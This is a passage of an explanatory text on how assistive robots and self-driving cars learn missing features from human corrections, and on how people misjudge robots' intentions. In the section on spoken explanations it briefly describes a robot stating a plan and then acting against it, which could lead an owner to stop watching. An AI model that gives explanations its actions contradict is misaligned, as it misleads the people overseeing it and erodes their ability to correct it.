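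Customers were still waiting for their NEO robots in July 2026. That month, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In April, 1X (2026) had announced full-scale production at its California factory, but the first robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home tests. The company also claims it sold its first year's capacity, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. Some of those sales may be only reservations, which require just a refundable $200 deposit. Even if only one in ten becomes a delivery, NEO will enter about 1,000 homes, far more than all of these trials of assistive arms combined.

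## How can a user teach a robot something it does not represent?

A 1X operator can teach NEO a task remotely, but only the owner knows that the glass by her bed has to stay where it is, and she may not think to mention this until the robot reaches for the glass. The most direct way to teach the robot at that moment is to correct it by taking its arm and moving it to where it should have gone.

Robots that learn from corrections typically score a path with a weighted sum of its features:

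reward = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* is a feature of the path, such as the mug's tilt, and each *w* is the weight the robot gives it. After a correction, the robot compares its planned path with the corrected one and shifts each weight in the direction that feature changed. This works well if the features include the user's reason for the correction. If they don't, the robot changes the weights of whatever other features differed, which is how the arm that a user guided around the laptop learned to choose long paths.

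### A choice that no feature explains

A robot can sometimes notice that it is missing something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from a standard model of a person who usually, but not always, picks what she likes best. If she chooses among paths with rewards *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, the probability that she picks path *i* is

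P(*i*) = exp(β*R*ᵢ) / [exp(β*R*₁) + exp(β*R*₂) + …]

When β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick any path, and when it is large, she almost always picks the one with the highest reward. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it by finding the value that makes her actual choices most probable. A high estimate means the robot's features explain her choices well, and an estimate near zero means they explain her choices little better than chance.

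Suppose a user picks path C from these three:

| Path | Nearness to the laptop | Tilt of the mug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot has a feature for nearness but none for tilt. If it assumes that she likes nearness, with a weight of +1, the probability of her choice is

P(C) = exp(β/2) / [exp(β) + 1 + exp(β/2)] = 1 / [1 + exp(β/2) + exp(−β/2)]

The two exponentials in the last denominator add up to 2 when β is 0, and to more than 2 otherwise. The best-fitting β is therefore 0, which makes P(C) 1/3. A weight of −1 swaps the two exponentials, so the answer is the same. She should have picked A if she liked nearness and B if she disliked it, so the robot's only feature does not explain her choice.

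Now give the robot a feature for tilt with a weight of −1, and let it ignore nearness. Path C has a reward of 0 and the others have −1. With β at 2,

P(C) = 1 / [1 + 2exp(−2)] ≈ 0.79

A larger β would bring the probability even closer to 1. (The weights have to keep a fixed overall size for any of this to mean much, because doubling the weights and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities.)

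One choice is weak evidence, though. Any feature that distinguishes path C from the other paths would explain the choice as well as tilt does, such as whether the path crosses a red mat. A β of 0 doesn't prove that tilt was the missing feature either. The user may want the mug at a middling distance from the laptop, and a robot that can only reward being closer or being farther away can't represent that preference.

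### Keeping the robot from learning the wrong lesson

Trying every combination of weights and β takes too long while someone is pushing on the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then finds the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If the actual push was much stronger than that, the user was probably after something else. The estimate is

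β ≈ *k* / [2λ(actual push² − weakest push²)]

where *k* is the number of dimensions in the push and λ is a constant that the designer sets.

In a simplified example that ignores the geometry of the robot's joints, the robot's only feature is the mug's height above the table. A user who wants the mug lower pushes almost straight down with 3.1 newtons, where 3 would have been enough. The squares of these two forces differ by about 0.6. Another user twists the mug upright with a 5-newton push that also happens to press it down with 3 newtons. Here the squares differ by 16, so the estimate of β is about 26 times lower.

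To find out which values of β should count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 people whose intentions they knew. From these the robot can turn β into *p*, roughly the probability that its features explain the correction, and it multiplies its learning step by *p*:

new weight = old weight + step size × *p* × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

If *p* is 1, the robot learns from the correction in the usual way. If *p* is 0, its weights stay as they were.

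Another 12 people tested this on a real robot arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. When the robot had the relevant feature, estimating β made no significant difference. When it lacked the feature, the older rule with a fixed β made the robot change its preferred height even though the user was only straightening the cup, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Estimating β greatly reduced both problems, and people reported having to undo fewer corrections. But they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the robot still had no feature for the cup's angle.

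Checking for a low β also can't detect every wrong lesson. In a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, β was low, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that it should keep the cup away from the laptop. In a home, such a robot would appear to have learned correctly until someone moved the laptop.

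Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could discard corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. That seems acceptable only when the robot is deciding what to learn from a correction. If a user pushes a fork away from her face, the arm should give way whether or not the robot can explain the push.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The robot can also use a low β as a cue to ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure in which the robot asks the user for "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. To give a trace, she moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is absent. For the laptop, she starts with the gripper above it and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and from other heights.

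The robot assumes that the feature falls along each trace, from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end, so every earlier position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with *n* positions gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 741 for a trace of 39 positions, the average length in the tests. A small neural network learns to assign each position a value that fits these comparisons, with some tolerance for unsteady hands. The robot adds the network to its list of features with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it couldn't explain, updates its weights and plans a new path.

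This is efficient because the user teaches only the missing feature. A demonstration of the whole task mixes what matters with how much each thing matters, and it contains few positions the user would want to avoid. Bobu and colleagues found that when a real robot arm did not represent one feature, traces produced a more accurate reward function and better paths than demonstrations, even though the demonstrations supplied more data points.

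An expert gave those traces. Twelve beginners also taught a simulated arm, and several said they knew what to show the robot but blamed the interface for their difficulties. The better teachers were more confident, before they saw the result, that the robot had learned the right feature, so asking users how well the teaching went might be an easy way to check it.

The method works poorly for some features. The robot learned only the rough shape of a feature that discouraged passing between two objects. It also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. Bobu and colleagues expect that people would find on-or-off rules tedious to teach this way, and might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The researchers also told the beginners which features to teach, but a user who has just pushed the arm away on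 instinct would first have to work out what bothered her.

### Asking which movements are alike

Similarity questions avoid this difficulty because the user never has to name or isolate a feature. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues show the user three movements and ask which two are most alike. Two movements may look different, but if both keep the mug upright and away from the laptop, she will probably pair them.

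From each answer, the robot adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that it computes for a movement. Let *d* be the squared distance between two movements in the embedding. For each movement in the matching pair, the training penalty is

max(*d* to its match − *d* to the odd one out + margin, 0)

If a movement's squared distance is 4 from its match and 1 from the odd one out, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 4. Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the odd one out away until the penalty reaches zero. The robot then learns what a user wants by asking which of two movements she prefers, using the embedding instead of a list of features.

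The two kinds of question are separate because a user's preferences change more often than the distinctions they depend on. She may want a mug carried low over the table one day, in case it slips, and high on another, to clear a steaming dish. Height matters in both cases, so the robot can keep the embedding and relearn only the preference.

For the ten volunteers described earlier, the robot predicted preferences better with the embedding than with an untrained network, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some volunteers judged the same movements differently depending on the on-screen viewing angle. Others struggled when two features changed at once. If one pair of paths matches in height and another in distance from the laptop, the user has to decide which similarity matters more, so her answer partly reflects a preference.

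### Ranking videos

Both methods learned from positions and joint angles, but a robot in a kitchen has to start from camera images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) addressed this by asking for rankings of three videos. They took a network already trained to recognise everyday images and retrained only its last layer so that distances between videos in the embedding matched the rankings.

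The method measures the distance between two videos with optimal transport, which pairs up their frames in whatever way makes the total difference smallest. This distance also determines the robot's reward, which is higher the more closely the robot's own video matches a demonstration that the user likes.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to push two objects into a goal area together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as an arm trained on the true reward. With only 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time. Arms that relied on other visual representations rarely succeeded more than 10% of the time. The same was true of an arm that learned to predict the reward directly from the same rankings, apparently because its network attended to irrelevant parts of the image.

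A simpler test in the same study is more relevant to safety. The robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. A representation trained only on demonstrations gave high rewards to videos in which the robot went through the zone, because the object still moved closer to the goal. The representation trained on rankings gave those videos low rewards.

No people took part in these experiments. A program that knew the true reward ranked the videos, so the rankings had no errors from fatigue or inattention. Tian and colleagues also gave the robot's control software the exact positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on images. A real kitchen would be harder, because people get tired and distracted, and the robot would have to estimate where objects are.

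### Choosing features with words

People can often describe what matters faster than they can show it. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) let a user give an instruction such as "bring me a fruit". Software lists the objects in the scene in words, and a language model, GPT-4, classifies each type of object or colour as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. The robot blanks out everything irrelevant in the demonstration images and learns the task from what remains.

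This method addresses the problem of the arm that learned to steer around red mats, because the robot can't learn anything from a mat that never appears in its input. In simulated tasks with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than robots trained on whole images, and coped better when the researchers changed the colours or added distracting objects. Eighteen people also tried choosing the relevant features themselves, and took far less time when they only had to check GPT-4's list than when they wrote their own. Checking the list hardly changed the robot's performance, but Peng and colleagues still recommend it where the stakes are high or people's preferences differ.

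They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which learned to fetch fruit and throw away drinks after one demonstration of each task. Most failures happened because the software found an object but described it badly. The simulator had supplied perfect descriptions, so the simulated results probably overstate how well the method works on a real robot.

Blanking out the scene is dangerous if the language model leaves "hand" off the list, because the robot then can't see the hand under the mug at all. Peng and colleagues tested a more cautious version that keeps the original image alongside the edited one, and it also worked well in changed scenes. That version seems the better choice near people.

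The method helps little with features that are hard to put into words. A user can easily name the laptop, but the robot still has to learn from the demonstrations exactly how close the mug may come to it and how far the mug may tip. Users who give the same instruction may also care about different things, so *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the approach to choose features based on the user's preferences as well as the task.

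### Teaching takes work

All of these methods take up the user's time, and the tests provide little evidence of how much time a disabled person at home would be willing to give.

| Method | What the person provides | Amount in the tests | Who provided it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature traces | Movements of the arm | 10 per feature | 12 people with technical backgrounds |
| Similarity questions | The two most alike of three movements | 100 per person, pooled | 10 people, mostly with technical backgrounds |
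| Ranked videos | An order for three videos | 25 to 150, plus 10 demonstrations | A program |
| Language-guided selection | An instruction, a check of the list and demonstrations | 10 to 50 demonstrations per simulated task | 18 people checked lists; a program gave the demonstrations |

If a person needs half a minute to watch three movements and answer a question about their similarity, 100 questions take 50 minutes. The ten volunteers answered 1,000 questions in total, which would take one person more than eight hours. People can share the work by pooling their answers, but only if they care about much the same distinctions.

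Feature traces need few examples but a lot of movement. If each trace took Henry Evans about 11 minutes, as long as fetching a can took him without the grasping aid, ten traces for a single feature would take nearly two hours. A caregiver could guide the arm for him, but the robot would then learn the caregiver's idea of a comfortable distance from his face.

More recent work tries to make teaching less frustrating. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask users to rank several robot behaviours at a time, which provides more information than a single choice. In the earlier example, a user who ranks C first shows that she dislikes tilt. Whether she ranks A or B second can show how she feels about nearness, since those two paths tilt the mug equally.

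Robots commonly choose what to show a user by picking behaviours they currently rate as equally good, so that her answer breaks the tie. Dennler and colleagues point out that as the robot's estimate improves, the behaviours chosen this way become mediocre by her standards, so she sees no progress even though the robot is learning. The main alternative is to show her variations on behaviours she has already ranked highly. These get better, but they become so alike that she can hardly tell them apart.

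Their method combines the two. The robot generates many variations around the current favourites, sorts them into one group for each option the user will rank, and shows her the centre of each group. In tests where people taught one robot how to hand over objects and another how to gesture, they preferred this method to the alternatives. However, it assumes that the robot already has the right features, so ranking cannot teach it a new one.

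### Unsteady hands

A tired or unwell user also gives noisier answers, and noise lowers β just as a missing feature does. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how the person behaves.

Repeated choices can help somewhat in telling a missing feature from random error. Suppose two users each choose three times among paths A, B and C. The first picks C every time because she dislikes tilt. The second has a tremor and ends up with each path once. If the robot records only nearness, the best-fitting β is 0 for both users, and each set of choices has a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04. If the robot adds tilt and sets β to 2, the probability of the first user's choices rises to 0.49 and that of the second user's falls to 0.01. The robot should therefore keep the new feature only for the first user.

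This test fails when an impairment is consistent. A user who can push the arm only to the left will correct it to the left every time, and the robot could mistake the limits of her reach for a preference. Bobu and colleagues suggest using the time someone takes to answer a similarity question to judge how much to trust the answer. But someone who controls a phone by voice, like the man in the campus feeding trial, may answer slowly even when sure. The robot would have to compare each response time with that user's usual pace.

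### Features that nobody has needed yet

Users correct what they see going wrong, so if a missing feature has never affected the outcome, the robot gets no correction and β does not fall. Suppose a visiting child reaches towards a feeding robot's arm at one meal in 500. The chance that this never happens in the first 100 meals is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The robot's features may explain every choice its user makes during those meals without including one for a child's hand. A high β therefore only means that the features have been good enough so far.

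Teaching such a feature in advance can itself be dangerous. A feature trace starts where the feature is strongest, so a user teaching a robot to keep a fork away from her eyes would have to start with the fork next to one eye. To do this safely, she would need a simulator or an empty gripper.

A language model could help by adding "hand" or "eye" to the robot's list of features before anyone gets hurt. But someone has to ask it about the right task, and in Peng and colleagues' tests, the instruction often named the thing to avoid, as in sweeping a block without touching a pan.

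### Why a passer-by cannot teach a car

A pedestrian can't correct a self-driving car the way a user can correct a home robot by taking hold of its arm. She doesn't know which path the car has planned, and she usually meets that car once, for a few seconds. If the car is about to hit her, it needs the correction before she can give it. Her reaction is also hard to interpret with the choice model, because she is choosing her own path, not the car's. If she jumps back, she may have expected the car to stop, or she may have seen a cyclist.

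Passengers are in a better position to teach a self-driving car than people on the kerb are. Bobu and colleagues mention that passengers might teach a car how fast to take curves. But the car would learn only what speed a passenger finds comfortable, and little about what a person on the kerb needs.

A fleet can make up for some of this with its combined mileage. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up about 200 times in Waymo's first 200 million, and a correction that engineers make after one encounter can reach every car. Cars can also collect their own prediction errors without anyone's help. If the software records where it expects a person to be in two seconds, it can later compare that with where she was. In Tempe, Uber's software kept predicting that the woman would stand still or follow the lane while she was walking across the road. Searching the records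 for people whose movements the software repeatedly predicted wrongly could find such cases, even when the software has no category for them.

This only works for distinctions that show up in how people move, and those movements depend partly on the car. If a car never gives way at a junction, pedestrians will learn to wait for it. Its logs will then contain thousands of correct predictions that people wait, but no record of whether those people thought they had the right of way. Fleet data also can't reveal a preference that nobody acts on, such as a wheelchair user's wish for more room.

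Companies could pay people to watch recordings and answer similarity questions, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is more like a pedestrian or a cyclist. The answers could give the software distinctions that traffic law leaves out. But the viewers would be judging the scene safely from the car's camera footage, and they might not share the expectations of a child or of someone who can't hear the car coming.

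In Austin, the school district tried to correct Waymo's cars on the children's behalf, but one still passed a stopped bus months later. In tests by Bobu and colleagues, by contrast, people who pushed on a robot arm could feel it change course before they let go.

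## What do people get wrong about the robot?

Most people who meet a robot have to work out from its appearance and movements what it can sense, what it will do next and who is controlling it. Researchers call the resulting representation of the robot a mental model. A mistake in this model can lead to injury even when the robot has represented the scene correctly. For example, a pedestrian who wrongly believes that a car is waiting for her may step in front of it.

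### Why has the car stopped?

A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street in the United States where there was no crosswalk. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped next to them instead and stayed there for 11 seconds. When they started to cross, it moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement while someone in the back seat shouted an apology.

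Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed this scene in *The Halting Problem* (2023), a study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), Brown explains that the car stopped to avoid hitting the family but did not understand their signals. The family's mistake was reasonable, because a human driver who stops beside people waiting to cross is normally letting them go first. A self-driving car can instead stop because its software predicts that someone might step out, and start again when that prediction changes.

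Enthusiasts chose which trips to film and upload, and the researchers studied short sequences closely instead of counting them. The videos therefore show how the misunderstanding happens, but not how often.

Brown later filmed self-driving cars at four-way stops, where drivers have to agree on who arrived first. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the cars take a long time to decide, and sometimes set off at the same time as another car, then stop. The other driver then can't tell whether the self-driving car is going or waiting. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) discusses the same problem in six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport. When a robot stops suddenly, people nearby may stop too, and then it is unclear who should go.

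The misreading can also start with a pedestrian's caution. *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, on Slashdot, summarises a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, who took one step into a crosswalk and then waited to see whether Waymo's cars would stop. Often they didn't. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, including forward motion. The cars may have kept going because Fowler stood still while he waited.

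People who live among these cars describe similar doubts. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 residents of US cities with driverless cars. Twenty were unsure whether a car had detected them, and 18 were unsure what it would do next. Nine described making eye contact with the car itself. The counts include only people who raised each point in their interview, so others may have had the same doubts without mentioning them.

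Nineteen of the 52 had become more cautious around the cars, but ten described people taking advantage of them, for instance by cutting in front or stepping off the kerb at the last second to make one stop. People who do this assume that the car has seen them and will always give way, an assumption that can go out of date. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo at a four-way stop in San Francisco that accelerated alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. The cars may therefore hesitate less than they did when Brown filmed them, and some of what residents had learned to expect may no longer hold.

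### Police and firefighters

Emergency crews need to know quickly whether a driverless car will obey them. In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA described driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) adds that some cars had failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. These are mistakes in the cars' representations, but they also leave a police officer unsure what a car will do. When she signals to a human driver, she can see from his face whether he has understood. If the driver's seat is empty, she can't tell whether the car has recognised her signal, whether a remote worker is looking at it, or whether she should start moving the car herself.

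A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how long that uncertainty can last. The traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that one member of the city's emergency staff then waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline. The head of the city's emergency department testified that officers at four or more junctions had to call Waymo or a tow truck to clear the cars, or move the cars themselves, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

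Waymo told the same hearing that it had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders online. An officer can learn from training how to disengage the driving system, but not what a particular stationary car is about to do. The training also needs updating when the cars change, and the emergency department's head told federal regulators that some of the cars' behaviour had improved and then got worse again.

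Remote assistance makes it harder to know who is in control. A worker in Michigan wrongly told the Waymo car in Austin that there was no school bus with active signals, but nobody on the street could have known a person was involved. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the industry of hiding how much it relies on such workers and asked NHTSA to investigate.

### Drivers who stop watching

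A driver using partial automation still has to catch the software's mistakes, so overestimating the software removes the system's main protection. Eight people interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had seen Tesla drivers misuse partial automation, for example by sleeping, working or hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand. One said that a car using partial automation had hit theirs from behind.

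The NTSB's findings on automation complacency in the Tempe crash are evidence that even someone paid to watch a mostly reliable machine can stop watching. Owners of partly automated cars have the same task, but no employer checks on them.

People's own experience with a robot can mislead them. By the rule of three, a driver who has made 300 trips without a serious software error can be fairly confident that such errors happen on fewer than 1% of trips. But at two trips a day, a 1% rate would mean about seven serious errors a year. She would need thousands of uneventful trips before it made sense to stop watching, and a software update could make her earlier trips a poor guide to later ones.

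Marketing may add to the problem. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had used misleading statistics to promote its Full Self-Driving software, and that such claims may affect how drivers use it. This is an allegation, and it would take a study of drivers to show that the claims changed their behaviour. Better information would not help every driver. Someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel already knows that the car requires her attention but has decided that the requirement is unnecessary, so a camera that checks where she is looking would probably do more good than another warning.

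Riders in driverless cars have no such duty. A rider who falls asleep does not make the car less safe, and her judgement matters mainly when she decides whether to get in. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders' trust tended to fall in bad weather and on complicated roads, and depended partly on their trust in government oversight. One rider was sure he understood the software well enough to know where it could drive safely, though he would have had few ways to check this from the back seat.

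### Humanlike bodies and hidden operators

People know roughly what cars do, but a humanoid robot's abilities are harder to judge because its body suggests that it can do whatever a person can. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's form, meaning the signals its appearance and labels give about what it can do, should match its abilities. Someone who sees a humanoid expects that it can pick up a box and that it will do so the way a person would, and both expectations can be wrong. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks human, but its joints let it stand up in ways that no person could, so a bystander could misjudge which areas around it are safe.

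Van Lier and colleagues want people to be able to anticipate what a robot might do, even if it isn't fully predictable. People can live with dogs, which don't share human values and often surprise their owners, because a dog's body and past behaviour show roughly what it might do. To make robots similarly easy to anticipate, they suggest that designers remove misleading features, such as eyes that can't see, or change the robot's abilities to fit its appearance. They also suggest that designers demonstrate and explain any mismatch that remains.

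These arguments are not based on tests with users, and the first remedy has drawbacks. A humanlike voice may lead people to expect too much understanding, but it may also be the easiest way for a blind user to follow what the robot is doing. Humanlike hands are useful in a kitchen designed for people. Many home robots will probably keep these features, so users will need demonstrations and explanations to correct the impression they give.

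Remote control is a harder case for this argument. 1X's NEO has the same body whether software or a remote employee is moving it, but its abilities differ greatly, so no single form can match both. An owner who watches it carry a pan of hot soup under an operator's control may reasonably expect the software to manage the same task the next day. The owner needs to know at each moment whether the software or an operator is in control, and a light or a sound could show this more reliably than the robot's movements.

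Home users already have to guess why a robot behaves as it does. Ko's caregiver blamed the courgettes, rather than the displaced camera, for the feeding robot's problem. If the caregiver was wrong, Ko could have given up a food that a simple repair would have let him eat.

### Motion that reveals the goal

A robot can show its intent through how it moves. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal as early as possible, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

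The two can conflict. Suppose a gripper starts at the middle of one edge of a table and can move to either of two objects near the opposite edge, 60 cm away. A mug stands 10 cm left of the middle and a glass of medicine 10 cm right of it. An observer assumes that the robot prefers short paths. For each object, she works out the detour, which is how much longer the robot's trip to that object would be than a straight one, and gives the object a probability proportional to exp(−0.3 × detour in cm). The robot is going for the glass, and she guesses the robot's target when the gripper is halfway across.

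| Gripper's position halfway | Detour if it wants the glass | Detour if it wants the mug | Probability she gives the glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm right of the middle (straight path) | 0 cm | 3.1 cm | 72% |
| 15 cm right of the middle (curved path) | 3.1 cm | 11.8 cm | 93% |

The curved path is more legible and adds only 3 cm of movement. But if she has just asked for the glass, she already knows the goal and expects the straight path, so the curve could look like a mistake.

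Legible motion can also mislead the observer. If her phone is on the same line as the mug and the glass, 30 cm right of the middle, the curved path's halfway point is exactly on the straight line to the phone, and the same formula gives the phone a probability of about 70%. If the robot's representation leaves out the phone, the movement meant to reveal its goal points to the wrong object. To move legibly, a robot therefore has to represent the goals the observer is considering.

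Sinha and colleagues cite research in which both kinds of motion make interaction feel safer, but they leave open whether the large models that now control some robots can produce either. Feeling safer is a weak measure, because an observer can feel safe and still misjudge where the arm is going. It would be better to stop the robot partway and ask the observer where the arm is going. Brown and colleagues note that most research on how robots should move among people takes place in simulations and laboratories, which are usually less busy than an airport or a kitchen.

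Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, recommends that a vehicle accelerate quickly when people make room for it. That would avoid many stand-offs, but it would also make it more dangerous for the vehicle to mistake a pause for making room, because a family that had only paused at the kerb would have less time to jump back.

### Displays and lamps on cars

Carmakers can add explicit signals. Waymo (2024) shows icons on the dome that holds its cars' lidar to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding. Nordhoff and colleagues asked their interviewees what such displays should show. Each kind of message can go wrong in a different way.

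| Message | Interviewees in favour, out of 52 | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative messages, such as an invitation to cross | 36 | A car in the next lane may not stop |
| What the car will do next | 32 | The plan may change after the message appears |
| Whether the car has detected someone | 30 | Detecting her doesn't mean that it will stop, and the message may refer to someone else |
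| Whether a person or software is driving | 10 | Other drivers may take advantage of the software |

In two of the experiments that Nordhoff and colleagues review, pedestrians crossed earlier when the car had a display, because they trusted it more and felt more confident. In several others, the display made no difference. Crossing earlier saves time when the car stops, but it is hard to call a success, because a pedestrian who used to wait until the wheels stopped turning no longer checks for herself that the car has stopped.

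Most of these tests also involved one pedestrian and one car in a simulator or virtual reality, where a wrong decision can't injure anyone. Researchers who worked outdoors used cars that appeared to drive themselves but had a human driver. A participant who steps into the road early in virtual reality may be more careful on a real street with traffic in both directions.

Several interviewees doubted that displays were needed. Sixteen thought the cars already drove cautiously enough, and eight saw displays as a temporary way to build trust. Eleven wanted both visual and sound signals so that blind and deaf pedestrians could use them. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds the condition that people must be able to judge whether a signal is authentic.

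The best response to the worry about misleading signals is to narrow the message. A car can largely guarantee a message that it has stopped and will stay stopped for the next few seconds, whereas a message inviting someone to cross also implies that every other vehicle on the road will let them cross safely. Even the narrower message requires software that keeps the car still while the display is on, whatever the planner calculates.

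Regulators are starting with the simplest message, which is that a car is driving itself. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when an automated driving system is operating a vehicle. According to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), the agency cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify such vehicles. It also expects the lamps to help emergency crews. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment warning that drivers could exploit a marked car by cutting in front of it or forcing it to yield.

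Some of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees already did this without a lamp. Fifty of the 52 mentioned the sensors as a way of recognising a driverless car. The lamps would make more difference on cars that look ordinary. They might also reduce confusion about Teslas, because the lamps would presumably stay off when a human driver was responsible for the car.

### Spoken explanations

A home robot could announce what it is about to do, so the owner who keeps her medicine by the bed could object before the robot takes the glass away. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models that produce text could explain intended actions and ask questions when they are uncertain. They propose this as a research direction and report no trial of it.

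They also describe how a robot can state a plausible plan and then do something that contradicts it. An owner who hears "I'll leave the glass where it is" may stop watching, so a false explanation could be worse than none. One safeguard would be to generate the explanation from the plan the motors will follow, and to stop the robot if its movement departs from that plan. The explanation could still be wrong about the scene. If the robot has mistaken the medicine for water, it will say that it is clearing away some water, but the owner can then correct it.

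### Feeling the robot's intention through the controls

Speech is too slow for someone who is steering an arm. Many assistive arms use shared autonomy, in which the robot guesses what the user is reaching for and combines her command with its own. She may then see the arm drift without knowing whether the robot has misunderstood her. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, tried to show her the robot's guess through the way the arm responds. While the robot is unsure of her goal, it resists her movement with a force in newtons of

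resistance = 10 × (2 − *d* cos θ) × speed

where θ is the angle between her direction and the direction the robot would choose, and speed is in metres per second. The number *d* rises from 0 towards 2 as the robot becomes more confident. If *d* is 1 and the arm moves at 10 cm per second, the resistance is 1 newton towards the robot's goal, 2 newtons sideways and 3 newtons directly away from it. Above a set level of confidence, the robot stops resisting and actively guides the arm instead.

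Twelve people, nine of them with robotics backgrounds, tested this in a laboratory after 15 minutes of instruction and practice. Each made 36 attempts to pick up stationery from a desk, using either a game controller or a device that can push back against the hand. They worked without assistance, with ordinary shared autonomy, or with shared autonomy and the added forces. In some attempts, they had to switch to another object once or twice when they heard a sound.

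The added forces made people significantly faster than either alternative. They also reduced disagreement, which Chen and colleagues measured as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's command and the robot's. This is 0 when the commands point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Compared with no assistance, ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce disagreement, and it increased disagreement when people kept changing their goal. Ten of the 12 people preferred the version with added forces.

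These results don't show how much of the benefit came from understanding. The forces inform the user, but they also guide the arm, so people could have become faster and agreed more with the robot without knowing what it had inferred. Participants did rate its cues as easier to understand, but nobody tested whether they could name the object the robot thought they wanted. The changes of mind were also scripted, and the robot knew all three possible objects.

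Wrong guidance may be especially hard to ignore when the user can feel it. Chen and colleagues partially address this by having the robot resist only until it is confident. But it measures confidence as the difference between the probabilities of its best and second-best guesses. If it gives three objects probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, its confidence is 65%, even if the user wants a fourth object that isn't on its list. She would then feel the arm guiding her towards an object she doesn't want.

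## Do large pretrained models already share our concepts?

The robot arm that guided its user's hand could choose only among the three objects that the researchers had listed in advance. A large pretrained model does not need such a list. It has learned from vast amounts of human text and images, covering things like hot pans, bleach and toddlers, so it may already make many of the distinctions that a user would otherwise have to teach it.

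Large pretrained models do well on questions about everyday dangers. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used a model to turn injury reports from US emergency departments into 319 short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models under test had to pick the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90%, presumably without engineers having written rules for such specific cases. A robot that learns only from its user's corrections would find out about most of these dangers too late to prevent the accident.

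### From images to movement

To control a robot, engineers usually turn a pretrained model into a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and an instruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one that runs on the robot itself.

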